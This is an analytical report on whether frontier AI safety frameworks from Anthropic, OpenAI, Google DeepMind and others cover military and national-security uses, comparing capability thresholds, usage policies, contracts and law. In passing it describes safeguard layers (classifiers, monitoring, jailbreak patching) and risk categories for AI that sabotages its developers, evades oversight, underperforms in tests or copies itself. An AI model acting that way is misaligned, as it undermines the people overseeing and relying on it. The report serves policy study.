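# Whether and how frontier AI safety frameworks cover military and national-security uses

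## What frontier safety frameworks are and what else governs military use of AI

A frontier safety framework is a policy in which an AI developer lists in advance the capabilities it would consider dangerous in its own models and sets out the stronger safeguards that a model with any of them would need. The developer tests its models for these capabilities. "Frontier" refers to the most capable models of the day. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all publish such frameworks, under different names.

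Armies, intelligence services and other state bodies use models from the developers that publish frontier safety frameworks. It is hard to tell how far the frameworks apply to these users, partly because the frameworks are narrow and partly because usage policies, contracts and laws also apply to them.

The frameworks are deliberately narrow. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, lists the criteria a risk must meet to belong in one. The model must add danger beyond what existing tools offer. The harm must be very large, which the Forum takes to mean severe harm to many people or economic damage in the tens of billions of dollars. There must be a credible path to that harm, and it must happen too fast to stop or be impossible to undo. A biased hiring tool does not meet these criteria, and in most cases neither would a single mistaken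 air strike.

### From a named capability to a safeguard

Biological weapons are the standard example. The first capability threshold listed in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers known kinds of chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches this threshold if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain such a weapon and use it, with serious potential for catastrophic damage.

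"Help" here means uplift, the ability a person gains from the model compared with what that person could do without it. A model that can recite a microbiology textbook does not necessarily reach the threshold, because the textbook is already in the library. Measuring uplift requires a baseline, and developers disagree about which one to use. OpenAI measures its equivalent threshold against the tools available in 2021, according to the text reprinted in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. A fixed baseline is clear, but the Frontier Model Forum points out that it could hold back a careful developer while others go ahead with weaker safeguards. If developers instead compare each new model with those already on the market, each release can appear to add little risk even as the total risk grows.

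METR lists three kinds of test that Anthropic ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025. Anthropic ran uplift trials to see how useful the model was to novices, measured how well it could automate the work of acquiring a pathogen, and scored it on LAB-Bench, a public set of biology questions. Deciding whether a model has passed a threshold still takes a good deal of judgement, because none of these tests directly measures whether somebody could build a weapon, and the developer has to infer the answer from proxies. Anthropic also concedes that it cannot yet give highly specific detail in advance on which evaluations will settle that decision.

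If the answer is yes, or if the developer cannot rule it out, the safeguards follow. For this threshold Anthropic applies a set that it calls ASL-3, for AI Safety Level 3. On its policy page Anthropic (2026) still carries the plan it drew up for them in October 2024, which has four layers:

- access controls, which fit the safeguards to the customer and the setting
- classifiers, which are separate machine-learning models that read prompts and answers as they pass and can block them
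- slower monitoring after the fact, in which a cheap model scans the traffic and hands anything suspicious to a stronger one
- a procedure for finding and patching jailbreaks, the tricks that users employ to get round the other layers

Other measures protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, because anyone who steals them can run the model without classifiers.

Under the access controls in its 2024 plan, Anthropic would vet a partner's trustworthiness and the benefit of its intended use, and could then adjust the standard safeguards for that partner. The current policy still allows exemptions from the classifiers for trusted users. For example, a government laboratory working on defences against anthrax might qualify.

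Anthropic also tests the safeguards themselves. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the company built an automated system to attack its biological-weapons classifiers and compared it with the bug bounties (paid competitions for outsiders) that the company ran between April and September 2026. The goal was for the system to find jailbreaks at least as well as all the outside participants combined. Anthropic declared the goal met in October, based on its own assessment, and developers mostly assess their own work under these policies.

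A developer can still release a model that reaches a threshold. The Frontier Model Forum separates the decision about whether a model has the worrying capability from the later decision about whether the risk that remains after safeguards is acceptable. OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, that Astra was its first model to meet the threshold it calls Critical for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI responded by preparing to release the model with stronger safeguards.

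A developer can declare a threshold met without pointing to any one model. On 10 November 2026, Anthropic told the US securities regulator that it had met its threshold for AI-driven acceleration of AI research. According to the filing, as quoted in Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), the company based this on what it expects from future models and on its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, Anthropic had published a system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, a report on the model's tests and safeguards, in which it judged with some uncertainty that the model had not met the threshold. Zinner notes that both statements can be true because the filing concerned the pace of the whole company, not just one model.

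### Where the frameworks came from

METR introduced the idea in 2023. Anthropic was the first company to publish a policy of this kind, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI. The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 19 September 2023, and OpenAI published a trial version of its Preparedness Framework later that year. The summary in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) describes the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risk below acceptable levels. The 2026 version loosened that commitment by separating what Anthropic plans to do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry but cannot commit to following alone.

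Governments then spread the practice. At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish such policies, and four more joined later. By December 2025, METR counted twelve companies that had published one: the five named above plus Amazon, Cohere, G42, Magic, Microsoft, Naver and NVIDIA. The Frontier Model Forum puts the number at "more than a dozen", so the figure depends slightly on who counts and what qualifies. All twelve policies on METR's list describe safeguards for deployed models, but only nine include capability thresholds, and only eight include conditions under which the company would halt development.

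The table lists the framework versions for the five developers that matter most here. The entries for Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI are current as of the end of 2025, and any of the three may have issued a newer version since.

| Developer | Framework | Version | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy | 3.4 | 8 July 2026 |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework | 2 | 15 April 2025 |
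| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework | 3.0 | September 2025 |
| Meta | Frontier AI Framework | 1.1 | July 2025 |
| xAI | Risk Management Framework | unnumbered | August 2025 |

Anthropic's entry is the fifth version the company brought into force between February and July 2026. OpenAI's entry, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), is much older. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI began rewriting the document in August 2026, after its agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. Two weeks later, OpenAI was still judging Astra under the Preparedness Framework.

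### Four kinds of rule

Suppose an engineer working for an army wants to use Claude, Anthropic's model, to write the control software for an armed drone. Four kinds of rules determine whether she may, and they do not all lead to the same answer.

Anthropic's framework focuses on what the model can do, and writing one such program would not cross any of its thresholds. The same is probably true of other developers' frameworks, since the dangers that METR finds most often in them are biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. One entry in Anthropic's table, on AI systems that might sabotage the people who rely on them, also depends on how much trust and access people have given the system, so Anthropic heads the relevant column "Capability or usage threshold". But Anthropic would not use the framework to decide whether this engineer may have her software.

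Anthropic's framework covers catastrophic risk. It leaves other concerns to the company's research on the effects of AI on society and to its usage policy, which sets out what customers may do with its models. A new edition of the usage policy took effect on 12 November 2026. According to The Insider's *Anthropic запретила грубое общение с ИИ Claude*, a Russian-language report that draws on The Verge, the ban on weapons development now extends to the software and components that make weapons work, and to mounting weapons on drones and other unmanned platforms. Anthropic attributed the change to repeated attempts to use Claude for weapon designs and control software. An engineer under the ordinary terms therefore may not use Claude for such work.

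The same edition bars customers from using Claude to watch people without their consent, or to decide whom to investigate, arrest or charge. Hindustan Times' *What did Anthropic say about abusing Claude AI?* (2026) lists weapons development and unauthorised surveillance among the uses that the new policy restricts. Anthropic can enforce such rules by closing accounts. The Insider writes that in September 2026 Anthropic reported blocking four accounts used by staff and contractors of Russian state media, who had prepared material with Claude for outlets such as RIA Novosti and RT.

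A contract sets what one customer may do, and it can be stricter or looser than the usage policy. A government exception relaxes the usage policy for a particular government customer. An any-lawful-use clause lets the government use the model for any purpose the law permits. If the engineer's army has a contract with an any-lawful-use clause, the usage policy's ban on drone software no longer determines what she may do. The public can read the usage policy on the developer's website but usually cannot read the contract. The 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense) was about contract terms of this kind and did not depend on Anthropic's safety framework.

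Laws apply within their scope whether or not anyone has agreed to them. Some, such as the law of armed conflict and surveillance statutes, apply to the military. Others apply to AI developers, and these have begun to overlap with safety frameworks. California's Senate Bill 53, in the passage METR reprints, requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a framework. In the European Union, developers that sign the Code of Practice under the AI Act commit to defining risk tiers for their models. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document to show how its practices line up with both. It is called the Frontier Governance Framework, the same title as Microsoft's safety framework. Anthropic also addresses legal requirements in separate documents, and it uses "catastrophic risk" in its own plain sense instead of following California's definition.

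These rules differ in how easy they are to change. A developer alone can rewrite its framework or usage policy, but it needs the customer's agreement to change a contract, and only a legislature can change a statute. A promise about military use is therefore more secure in a contract or statute than in a framework or usage policy.

People can break a usage policy or a contract, but a classifier deployed under a safety framework is part of the product. It blocks a question about enhancing a pathogen whether a teenager or a defence ministry asks it, unless the developer has switched it off for that customer. A framework can therefore affect government users even though it was written with other people in mind.

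### What counts as military and national-security use

The phrase covers a wide range of work, much of it dull. For present purposes it includes:

- logistics, such as forecasting the demand for fuel and spare parts or planning transport
- intelligence analysis, such as translating intercepted messages, summarising reports and searching large archives for links between people and places
- targeting support, where a system sifts sensor data and proposes or ranks things to strike, and a person takes the decision
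- control of weapons, where software steers a weapon or the vehicle that carries it, or itself decides when to fire
- offensive cyber operations, which means breaking into an adversary's computers to spy on them or disable them
- surveillance of people's movements, messages or faces, including those of a state's own citizens
- weapons research, from artillery shells to nuclear warheads

These uses overlap. An analyst who asks a model to summarise a week of drone footage is doing intelligence work, but if a colleague then uses the summary to choose a building to strike, the same text has become targeting support. Because the model does the same thing in both cases, a test of the model alone could not distinguish them. A rule about use could, provided that someone can see how the summary is used.

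Some of these activities involve abilities that the frameworks track. Offensive cyber operations require the skill for which OpenAI designated Astra Critical, although defenders need much of the same skill to patch flaws. Research on chemical or biological weapons resembles the example at the start of this section. Usage policies, rather than the frameworks, cover surveillance and the control of weapons. According to The Insider, the new edition of Anthropic's policy requires that when a model controls equipment that could injure people, a qualified operator can stop it.

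Whether a use is military also doesn't always depend on who the user is. A defence ministry that runs its payroll through a chatbot is a military user with an ordinary use, while a private start-up's use is military if it writes guidance code for missiles.

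## The capabilities the thresholds measure and the military uses they leave out

The thresholds cover few of the military uses listed above, apart from offensive cyber operations and research on chemical or biological weapons. None of the seven developers compared below has a threshold for choosing targets, steering a weapon or surveilling a population.

### Anthropic's four thresholds

One of the four rows in Anthropic's table covers known chemical and biological weapons and is about people with little training. Anthropic recommends that any developer whose model reaches this threshold make a strong argument that the model will not make individuals or fairly small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe, whether they use the product or steal the weights.

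For novel chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic considers a better-equipped team, with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes. To invent a new agent, such a team would normally have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. A model reaches the threshold if it can do that specialist's part of the work, from designing the agent to releasing it, and the weapon could cause an event at least as bad as COVID-19. Anthropic compares the team's chances with what they would have been using the best AI models of 2023, a baseline two years later than the one OpenAI uses for biological weapons.

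The row on misaligned systems concerns AI that might act against the intentions of the people who run it. It covers systems that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets, along with some capacity to pursue goals on their own and hide what they are doing. The threshold is met when such a system could plausibly carry out sabotage that permanently and substantially raises the odds of a later global catastrophe. For now, Anthropic has AI companies in mind, where a model could tamper with the training of its successors or with the evidence about their safety.

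The last row covers automated research in fields where rapid progress could threaten international security or upset the balance of power. Anthropic measures this only for AI research. The threshold is met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI progress runs at double its normal rate for reasons that plausibly have a lot to do with automation. In Anthropic's example of doubling, computing power and efficiency each triple in a normal year, so the effective scale of the models grows ninefold. Two years of such progress in one year would mean 81-fold growth.

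The threshold is hard to apply even when it is expressed in numbers. Before Anthropic declared the threshold met in November, its risk report of August 2026 put the acceleration at less than a factor of two, according to Zinner. METR, which had access to the unredacted report, calculated 1.97 from the report's own figures. It thought Anthropic might plausibly have crossed the threshold by 15 July, though most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not.

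Anthropic's table has no row for cyberattacks, although most other developers have a threshold for them. If a Claude model became able to break into a foreign ministry's network, that alone would not cross any of the table's thresholds.

### OpenAI's tracked categories and its four risk areas

OpenAI sets two capability thresholds, High and Critical. A model at the High threshold significantly increases the risk of severe harm through an existing route, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards in place before releasing it. A model at the Critical threshold opens a new route to severe harm with no ready precedent, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards in place during development. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

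Three Tracked Categories have these levels:

- **Biological and chemical.** High means helping a novice make a known threat. Critical means enabling an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one, or completing the whole engineering or synthesis of a biological threat without a person.
- **Cybersecurity.** High means automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or automating the discovery and use of valuable security flaws. Critical is the level OpenAI assigned to Astra.
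- **AI self-improvement.** High is equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant. Critical means fully automated AI research. One sign of it would be a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months.

The cybersecurity thresholds come closest to measuring a military skill directly. OpenAI lists hacking military systems among the dangers of a model that reaches its Critical threshold, and an army's own cyber unit would want the model for the same purpose.

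OpenAI also keeps a list of Research Categories for dangers it wants to study but does not yet track. These are nuclear and radiological weapons, long-range autonomy (carrying out a long series of harmful actions without human direction), deliberate underperformance in tests, undermining safeguards, and the ability of a model to copy itself and survive on its own. None of these categories has a High or Critical level.

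OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, its document for Californian and European requirements, uses a different set of four risk areas: cyber offence, CBRN, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Each area except harmful manipulation has three tiers. The upper two tiers for cyber offence and CBRN nearly repeat the High and Critical thresholds of the Preparedness Framework. The CBRN area includes nuclear and radiological weapons by name, but its upper two tiers describe only biological and chemical ones. Harmful manipulation has no tiers because OpenAI considers its approach there exploratory and expects monitoring after release to work better than testing beforehand.

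This document sets a much lower bar for harm, which includes the risk that a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident. One strike on a crowded building could exceed that. Targeting is left out because it is not one of the four risk areas, regardless of how much harm it could cause.

Loss of control is a little more relevant to combat, since OpenAI includes in this category autonomous conduct that would be murder or assault if a human did it. That might cover a drone that attacked people against its operator's commands, but probably not one that attacked the people it was sent to attack, since its operator would still be in control.

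### Google DeepMind and four other developers

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. In version 3.0 of its framework, three of them concern misuse. A model reaches the CBRN level if it gives actors with low to medium resources enough uplift to cause additional expected harm on a severe scale. The cyber level uses the same measure for high-impact attacks. A model reaches the harmful manipulation level if it can systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings and would likely cause severe harm as a result.

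Two more levels concern AI research. A model reaches one if its use has sped up AI progress substantially beyond historical rates, and the other if it can fully automate the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at roughly comparable cost. Google DeepMind also has exploratory levels for what it calls instrumental reasoning. A model reaches these if it understands its situation and can evade oversight well enough that the company cannot rule out the model undermining human control.

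The manipulation level could matter to armies, since many of them run influence campaigns against foreign populations. But it measures how well a model changes people's minds, and translating leaflets for a ministry would require far less capability than the level describes.

The other four developers choose from much the same list. The table gives their frameworks as they stood at the end of 2025.

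| Developer | Areas covered | How the developer draws the line |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | Cybersecurity; chemical and biological weapons | By outcome: whether the model would uniquely enable someone to carry out a scenario that could end in catastrophe |
| xAI | Malicious use, including weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks; loss of control | By behaviour: for example, the system must answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions |
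| Microsoft | CBRN weapons; offensive cyber operations; advanced autonomy | By capability, on a scale from low to critical |
| Amazon | CBRN weapons; offensive cyber operations; automated AI research | By capability, with one critical threshold for each area |

xAI's line is different in kind, because it depends on what the finished system agrees to answer. A model that knows how to make nerve gas and refuses to explain it would stay within the limit. This could matter for a government customer whose version refuses less, if xAI tested that version separately.

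Microsoft's and Amazon's frameworks both use the phrase "offensive cyber operations", which is also the military term. Both focus on what a model could add to an attacker's abilities, and neither has a separate threshold for operations ordered by a government.

### How OpenAI decides what to track

OpenAI is unusually explicit about why something belongs on its list. Its five criteria resemble those of the Frontier Model Forum, described earlier, with the important addition that the danger must be measurable. OpenAI tracks a capability when the risk it creates is:

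1. **Plausible**: OpenAI can identify a causal path from the capability to severe harm, with frontier AI as part of it.
2. **Measurable**: tests exist, or OpenAI can build them, that closely track the potential for that harm.
3. **Severe**: at least one plausible scenario reaches the thousands of casualties or the hundreds of billions of dollars.
4. **Net new**: nobody could bring about the outcome with existing tools, such as those of 2021, at that scale, at that cost or with that actor's means.
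5. **Instantaneous or irremediable**: people feel the harm at once, or nobody has a feasible way to repair it.

In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework because the risks did not fit the criteria, and it argued that many of them need society-wide solutions. It also moved nuclear and radiological weapons to the Research Categories, for reasons that had more to do with secrecy and physical barriers. Most of the knowledge needed for a working bomb is classified, and a builder would also need fissile material and specialised equipment.

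### Four military uses against the five criteria

OpenAI does not list any of the four uses below as a category, or discuss them when explaining how it chose its categories. The verdicts on them are therefore interpretations of its criteria, and a few are debatable.

| Use | Plausible | Measurable | Severe | Net new | Instantaneous or irremediable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeting support | Yes | No | Yes, over a campaign | Doubtful | Yes |
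| Autonomous weapons | Yes | Partly | Yes, in large numbers | For small groups, not for armies | Yes |
| Mass surveillance | Doubtful | Partly | Not as OpenAI defines harm | Yes | Mostly no |
| Nuclear command | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes |

A targeting-support system might review a week of drone footage and give officers two hundred buildings to consider striking. Its errors could lead directly to harm, since some of the buildings will be the wrong ones and the officers may be too hurried to notice. Over a long campaign, the harm could include thousands of deaths and would be irreversible.

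Measuring the danger is much harder. A laboratory can test how often a model mistakes a school bus for a troop lorry. But OpenAI wants tests that closely track the potential for severe harm, and the harm from targeting also depends on how long each officer gets to check a building and how many civilian deaths commanders will accept. More help to an attacker using a pathogen means more danger, but it is unclear whether a more accurate targeting model raises or lowers the harm, since it might cause fewer wrongful deaths per strike and also lead an army to carry out many more strikes.

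Whether the harm is net new is debatable. The Pentagon's Project Maven began applying machine learning to drone footage in 2017, so software that identifies possible targets is older than OpenAI's 2021 baseline. But OpenAI allows an outcome to count as new because of its scale or cost, so a system that produced targets a hundred times faster might qualify.

Autonomous weapons are somewhat easier to test. A developer could put a model in a simulator and see whether it can fly a drone, find a vehicle and hit it, although the real damage would also depend on the aircraft and the explosive. Large language models are mostly too slow to steer a weapon from moment to moment, so a model is more likely to cause harm by writing the control software, as in the earlier example of the engineer. If an army built thousands of such weapons, the harm could be severe and irreversible.

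The difficulty is the fourth criterion, which compares what an actor can do with AI to what the same actor could do without it. An army can already kill thousands of people with artillery, and navies have for decades had guns that automatically fire on incoming missiles. But a small militant group that could launch a thousand coordinated drones would have a new capability. The same weapon can therefore meet the criterion for the militants but not for a defence ministry, even if the ministry would build far more of them.

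**Mass surveillance.** The fourth criterion is the easiest for mass surveillance to meet. Reading everything a population writes used to take more analysts than any state could pay for, and a language model removes much of that cost. Developers could also test some of the skills involved, such as matching an anonymous account to a named person, though the harm would depend on what data the state holds.

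OpenAI's definition of severe harm excludes surveillance because it counts only deaths, grave injuries and financial losses. People who stop going to demonstrations because the state reads their messages lose something important that the definition does not count. Surveillance can lead to mass killing, but only after police, courts and politicians have acted on it, so the causal path is long and the harm builds slowly. A later government could also, in principle, delete the database. OpenAI's reasoning about persuasion would probably apply to surveillance too, since both endanger political life gradually.

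**Nuclear command** covers the use of a model in systems that warn of a nuclear attack, advise leaders or carry their orders. No other use on the list could cause so much harm so quickly. A false alarm, or a summary that left out an analyst's doubts, might push a leader towards launching.

It nevertheless fails the fourth criterion on a strict reading, because the outcome does not require frontier AI. In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system mistook reflected sunlight for American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that the alarm was false. Measurement is also difficult, because there have been few real nuclear crises to test a model against and states keep most details of their command systems secret. OpenAI's Research Category for nuclear weapons doesn't cover this case, because it concerns someone making or acquiring a weapon undetected, and the users here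 already have the weapons.

Among the remaining uses, logistics and routine intelligence analysis do not lead directly to mass death, and their effects depend on what the army does next. Research on conventional weapons mostly fails the "net new" criterion for states, because they already design shells and missiles. A model that let a small group design a guided missile on its own would come closer to meeting OpenAI's criteria, if OpenAI could identify a severe enough scenario.

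OpenAI does not apply the criteria mechanically, though. It tracks AI self-improvement, which would cause harm only indirectly, by speeding up AI research until new dangers arrive too fast for human oversight to keep up. OpenAI could accept an equally indirect path to harm for targeting or surveillance. It also created the Research Categories for capabilities that fail the criteria but could still contribute to severe harm. Targeting support and nuclear command seem to fit that description well, so a lack of good tests cannot fully explain why they are missing from both lists.

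### Where the frameworks come close to military use

Anthropic comes closest in its row on automated research, which lists weapons development among the fields where rapid progress could endanger international security. It then limits its evaluations, "for now", to AI research, because AI research probably suits the current strengths of AI systems and is easier to assess than the other fields. It adds that faster AI research could by itself bring on all the other dangers very quickly.

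In that last argument, AI research serves as an early warning for the rest. If models learn to automate AI research before missile design, watching for the first gives Anthropic time to prepare for the second. But that order is not guaranteed. Someone could speed up a weapons programme by connecting a fairly ordinary model to good engineering software and a large archive of test data, without any effect on AI research. Anthropic's test would not detect this, because both ways of meeting the threshold refer only to AI.

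Meeting the threshold does not lead to a test for weapons either. Anthropic plans to respond with better security against theft, extensive logging of its own AI development, closer study of its models' behaviour and stronger internal attacks on its safeguards. These measures could make it harder for outsiders to misuse or steal a model, but they do not measure how much the model would help a missile designer who is a legitimate customer. Since the company now considers the threshold met, its argument about the other dangers arriving quickly seems to make a first assessment of weapons development more urgent.

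The row on misaligned systems, by contrast, depends on where people deploy the model, so it could cover some military uses. Anthropic expects that the row may one day apply to systems in government and other high-stakes settings. A model that managed a defence ministry's networks with wide access and little supervision might fit the description, even if the same model in a travel agency did not.

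Anthropic's current analysis still focuses mainly on risks inside the company. The August 2026 edition of its *Risk Report* (2026) bases its case about misalignment on eight claims, such as that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. In the part of the fifth claim that deals with customers' use, Anthropic argues that misalignment that is already known, or that appears only in certain settings, is less likely to cause a catastrophe through outside use than through use within the company. It rates such harm from outside use as only "somewhat likely to be mitigated".

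Even a full assessment of government systems under this row would address only some of the concerns about military AI. The row covers models that sabotage the people relying on them. A model that faithfully helps a government plan an unlawful war is not misaligned with its user, so the threshold does not cover that use.

Nuclear weapons are the closest OpenAI comes to covering a military use. OpenAI writes that their development "cannot be fully studied outside a classified context", and repeats the point in its May 2026 governance document. A meaningful test would have to compare the model's answers with real weapon designs, which private companies are generally not allowed to hold. OpenAI therefore plans to work with US national-security officials, and in the meantime builds its models to refuse high-risk questions about making weapons.

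This is a good reason for not publishing a nuclear test, but a weaker one for having no threshold, since OpenAI could describe the capability in general terms and leave the measurement to cleared experts. It also creates an awkward dependence, because the officials who can judge a model's nuclear knowledge work for a state that has nuclear weapons and buys AI models.

None of this applies to the other omissions, because a developer does not need secret designs to test whether a model can pick out faces in a crowd or link phone records to names.

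### Two assessments of the frameworks

Researchers outside the companies have tried to assess the frameworks more systematically. In *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation practices*, Coggins, Saeri, Daniell and colleagues (2025) analysed OpenAI's framework using affordance theory, which studies what an object or a rule makes easier or harder to do. For each passage, they asked whether it requests, demands, encourages, discourages, refuses or allows a given action by OpenAI. They then compared the dangers in the framework with those in the MIT AI Risk Repository, a large catalogue that includes surveillance, weapons, discrimination and misinformation.

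They found that the framework requests evaluation of only a small minority of the risks in the catalogue, encourages the release of models with "Medium" capabilities for causing severe harm, and allows OpenAI's chief executive to release more dangerous ones.

The finding about coverage confirms by a separate method that the omissions go well beyond military uses. It is less damning than it sounds, because the catalogue includes many harms that OpenAI never meant this framework to cover. The point about "Medium" models also needs qualifying, because OpenAI dropped that label in version 2 and now sets requirements only from High upwards. The framework's text clearly supports the point about the chief executive, because it lets OpenAI's leadership reject the recommendations of its internal safety group, with a board committee overseeing these decisions.

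In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray, Campos and colleagues (2025) assessed twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries. The criteria cover risk identification, risk analysis and evaluation, risk treatment, and risk governance. The frameworks scored between 8% and 35%. A company that adopted the best existing practice among the twelve on every criterion would still score only 52%.

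The frameworks most often lacked numerical limits on acceptable risk, capability thresholds for pausing development, and a systematic search for unknown risks. The lack of a systematic search matters most for military uses, because a developer that starts with biological weapons, cyberattacks and AI research, and never searches methodically for other routes to catastrophe, is unlikely to consider nuclear command. The percentages are weak evidence of military coverage, because they measure the quality of risk management across all subjects and depend on how the researchers weighted and scored each criterion. They also describe the frameworks as they stood in 2025, before Anthropic rewrote its own.

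### The developers' case for narrow frameworks

Developers can reply that much of this criticism is about limits they built into the frameworks by design. Anthropic deliberately limits its framework to catastrophic risk and relies on its usage policy for much of the rest. OpenAI says it set a high bar for harm so that the worst dangers get attention in proportion to their size, and that its other safety work addresses many lesser harms.

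There are good reasons to limit thresholds to a few capabilities that can be tested. Thresholds are useful because they can force a decision about a particular model, but they will rarely do so if nobody knows how to test for them. A team that had to evaluate every release for fifty kinds of misuse might do all fifty badly. A rule about conduct is also better suited to surveillance, because testing a model cannot show whose letters it will be used to search.

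The coverage of a narrow framework can still expand. Anthropic's policy sets only a minimum list of threats for its Risk Reports, and it requires each report to give the criteria the company used to choose which catastrophic risks to assess. Anthropic could add nuclear command to its next report, or explain why it did not, without amending the policy.

The reply's weak point is its reliance on usage policies. A framework requires a developer to act before release, but a usage policy takes effect only when the developer discovers a violation. A large customer can also press the developer to relax the policy. In February 2026, The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up* reported that on 24 February, the day Anthropic published version 3.0 of its framework, Pete Hegseth, the head of the Department of War, gave the company until the end of the week to relax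 its usage policies. Anthropic said these policies did not allow Claude to be used for domestic surveillance or autonomous lethal activities.

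## How the frameworks treat states, as attackers and as trusted users

A state can be an attacker that steals a developer's model or uses it to build weapons. It can also be a customer that the developer trusts with abilities the public does not get. Anthropic has written a good deal about attackers, while much of what OpenAI published in 2026 concerns government customers.

### State weapons programmes

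In March 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025) added CBRN-4, a threshold that refers to states directly. It requires stronger safeguards for a model that could substantially help a moderately resourced state programme, with its own experts, to develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, whether by designing a new weapon, greatly speeding up existing work or removing most of the technical barriers. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) gives a narrower working definition that covers only biology. A model meets that definition if it could help a team with the skills of entry-level PhD biologists come close to matching a world-class, state-backed bioweapons team.

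The policy no longer contains that threshold. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, and in May it revised the row on novel chemical and biological weapons to fit the threat it had in mind more closely. The row in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) is about replacing a scarce specialist, as described earlier, and does not mention state programmes. The well-funded team that Anthropic describes could still be a state laboratory, but it could also be a rich terrorist group, so the new wording is broader in that respect.

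The current thresholds are narrower in other respects. They no longer cover radiological and nuclear weapons, or the acceleration of existing work. Suppose a state laboratory with experienced chemists already makes a known nerve agent. A model that halved the production time might have counted as a substantial acceleration in 2025, but it would probably meet neither of the current thresholds, because the agent is not new and the chemists are not beginners.

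In 2025, Anthropic expected CBRN-4 to require ASL-4 safeguards, which it had not yet specified but which would include protection against theft by states. For novel weapons, it now plans to apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to a wider range of uses, and to tell policymakers about the most worrying routes to such a weapon. The policy still includes security against states, but only among its recommendations for the whole industry.

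### Thieves and insiders

A state that cannot get a dangerous ability as a customer can try to steal the model's weights. In a 2024 report that Anthropic cites as guidance, the research organisation RAND set out five security levels, based on the strongest attacker that a developer should be able to stop:

- **SL1:** amateurs who spend a few days on the attempt
- **SL2:** a capable professional who spends several weeks
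- **SL3:** criminal syndicates and insiders, with about ten people and up to $1 million
- **SL4:** the standard operations of leading state hackers, with about a hundred people, a year and up to $10 million
- **SL5:** the top-priority operations of the most capable states, with about a thousand people, several years and up to $1 billion

Anthropic recommends roughly SL4 security for models that reach its thresholds for novel weapons or automated research. Security at that level would stop much state espionage, but not a campaign that a major power had made a top priority.

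ASL-3 security is weaker and corresponds roughly to RAND's third level. As Anthropic defined it in 2025, it should stop criminals, terrorists, corporate spies and state hackers who use broad, untargeted techniques. It does not have to stop state programmes that target Anthropic specifically, or the ten or so other groups with state-level resources that can build new attacks on unknown flaws.

Anthropic left these state attackers out because it expected them to gain little. Before relying on ASL-3 for a model, it had to check that the model did not need ASL-4, and a model that passed this check should not meaningfully increase a state's ability to do harm. The exclusion therefore made sense only while the models had little to offer a state. But the check covered weapons and AI research, while Anthropic had only placed cyber operations under "ongoing assessment", so a model could pass and still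 be very useful to a state's hackers.

Version 2.2 also narrowed the range of insiders that ASL-3 security must stop. Until May 2025, Anthropic excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". It then excluded every insider under a state's control, along with all "sophisticated" insiders. Anthropic defines sophistication by access rather than skill, so the term covers anyone who has standing access to the systems that process the weights or can request temporary access. An engineer who worked with the weights every day and sold them to a foreign intelligence service would be excluded under both categories.

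Anthropic reasoned from the scenarios it feared most. For weapons, it worried about many people using an unguarded model. It thought a universal jailbreak, a trick that defeats the safeguards on almost any question, was more likely to cause this than theft, and only a few employees might be able to steal the weights. For automated research, it feared that the model would sabotage the company's work from inside, which requires no theft.

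The argument about weapons is reasonable if the thief keeps the weights private. A state that published them, or lost them to another thief, would give everyone access to the unguarded model at once. The timing is also awkward, because Anthropic relaxed the standard just before it had to meet it. It released Claude Opus 4, its first model under ASL-3, eight days after the change took effect.

The current recommendations for automated research again cover insiders and states. A developer whose models reach the automated-research threshold should show that even malicious employees with the highest access, up to the chief executive, would get no significant help from the models in causing a catastrophe. It should show the same for outside users, "including those backed by top-tier states". Anthropic declared this threshold met in November 2026, so the recommendations apply to its models, although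 it does not commit to following them unilaterally.

### The trusted-user rule

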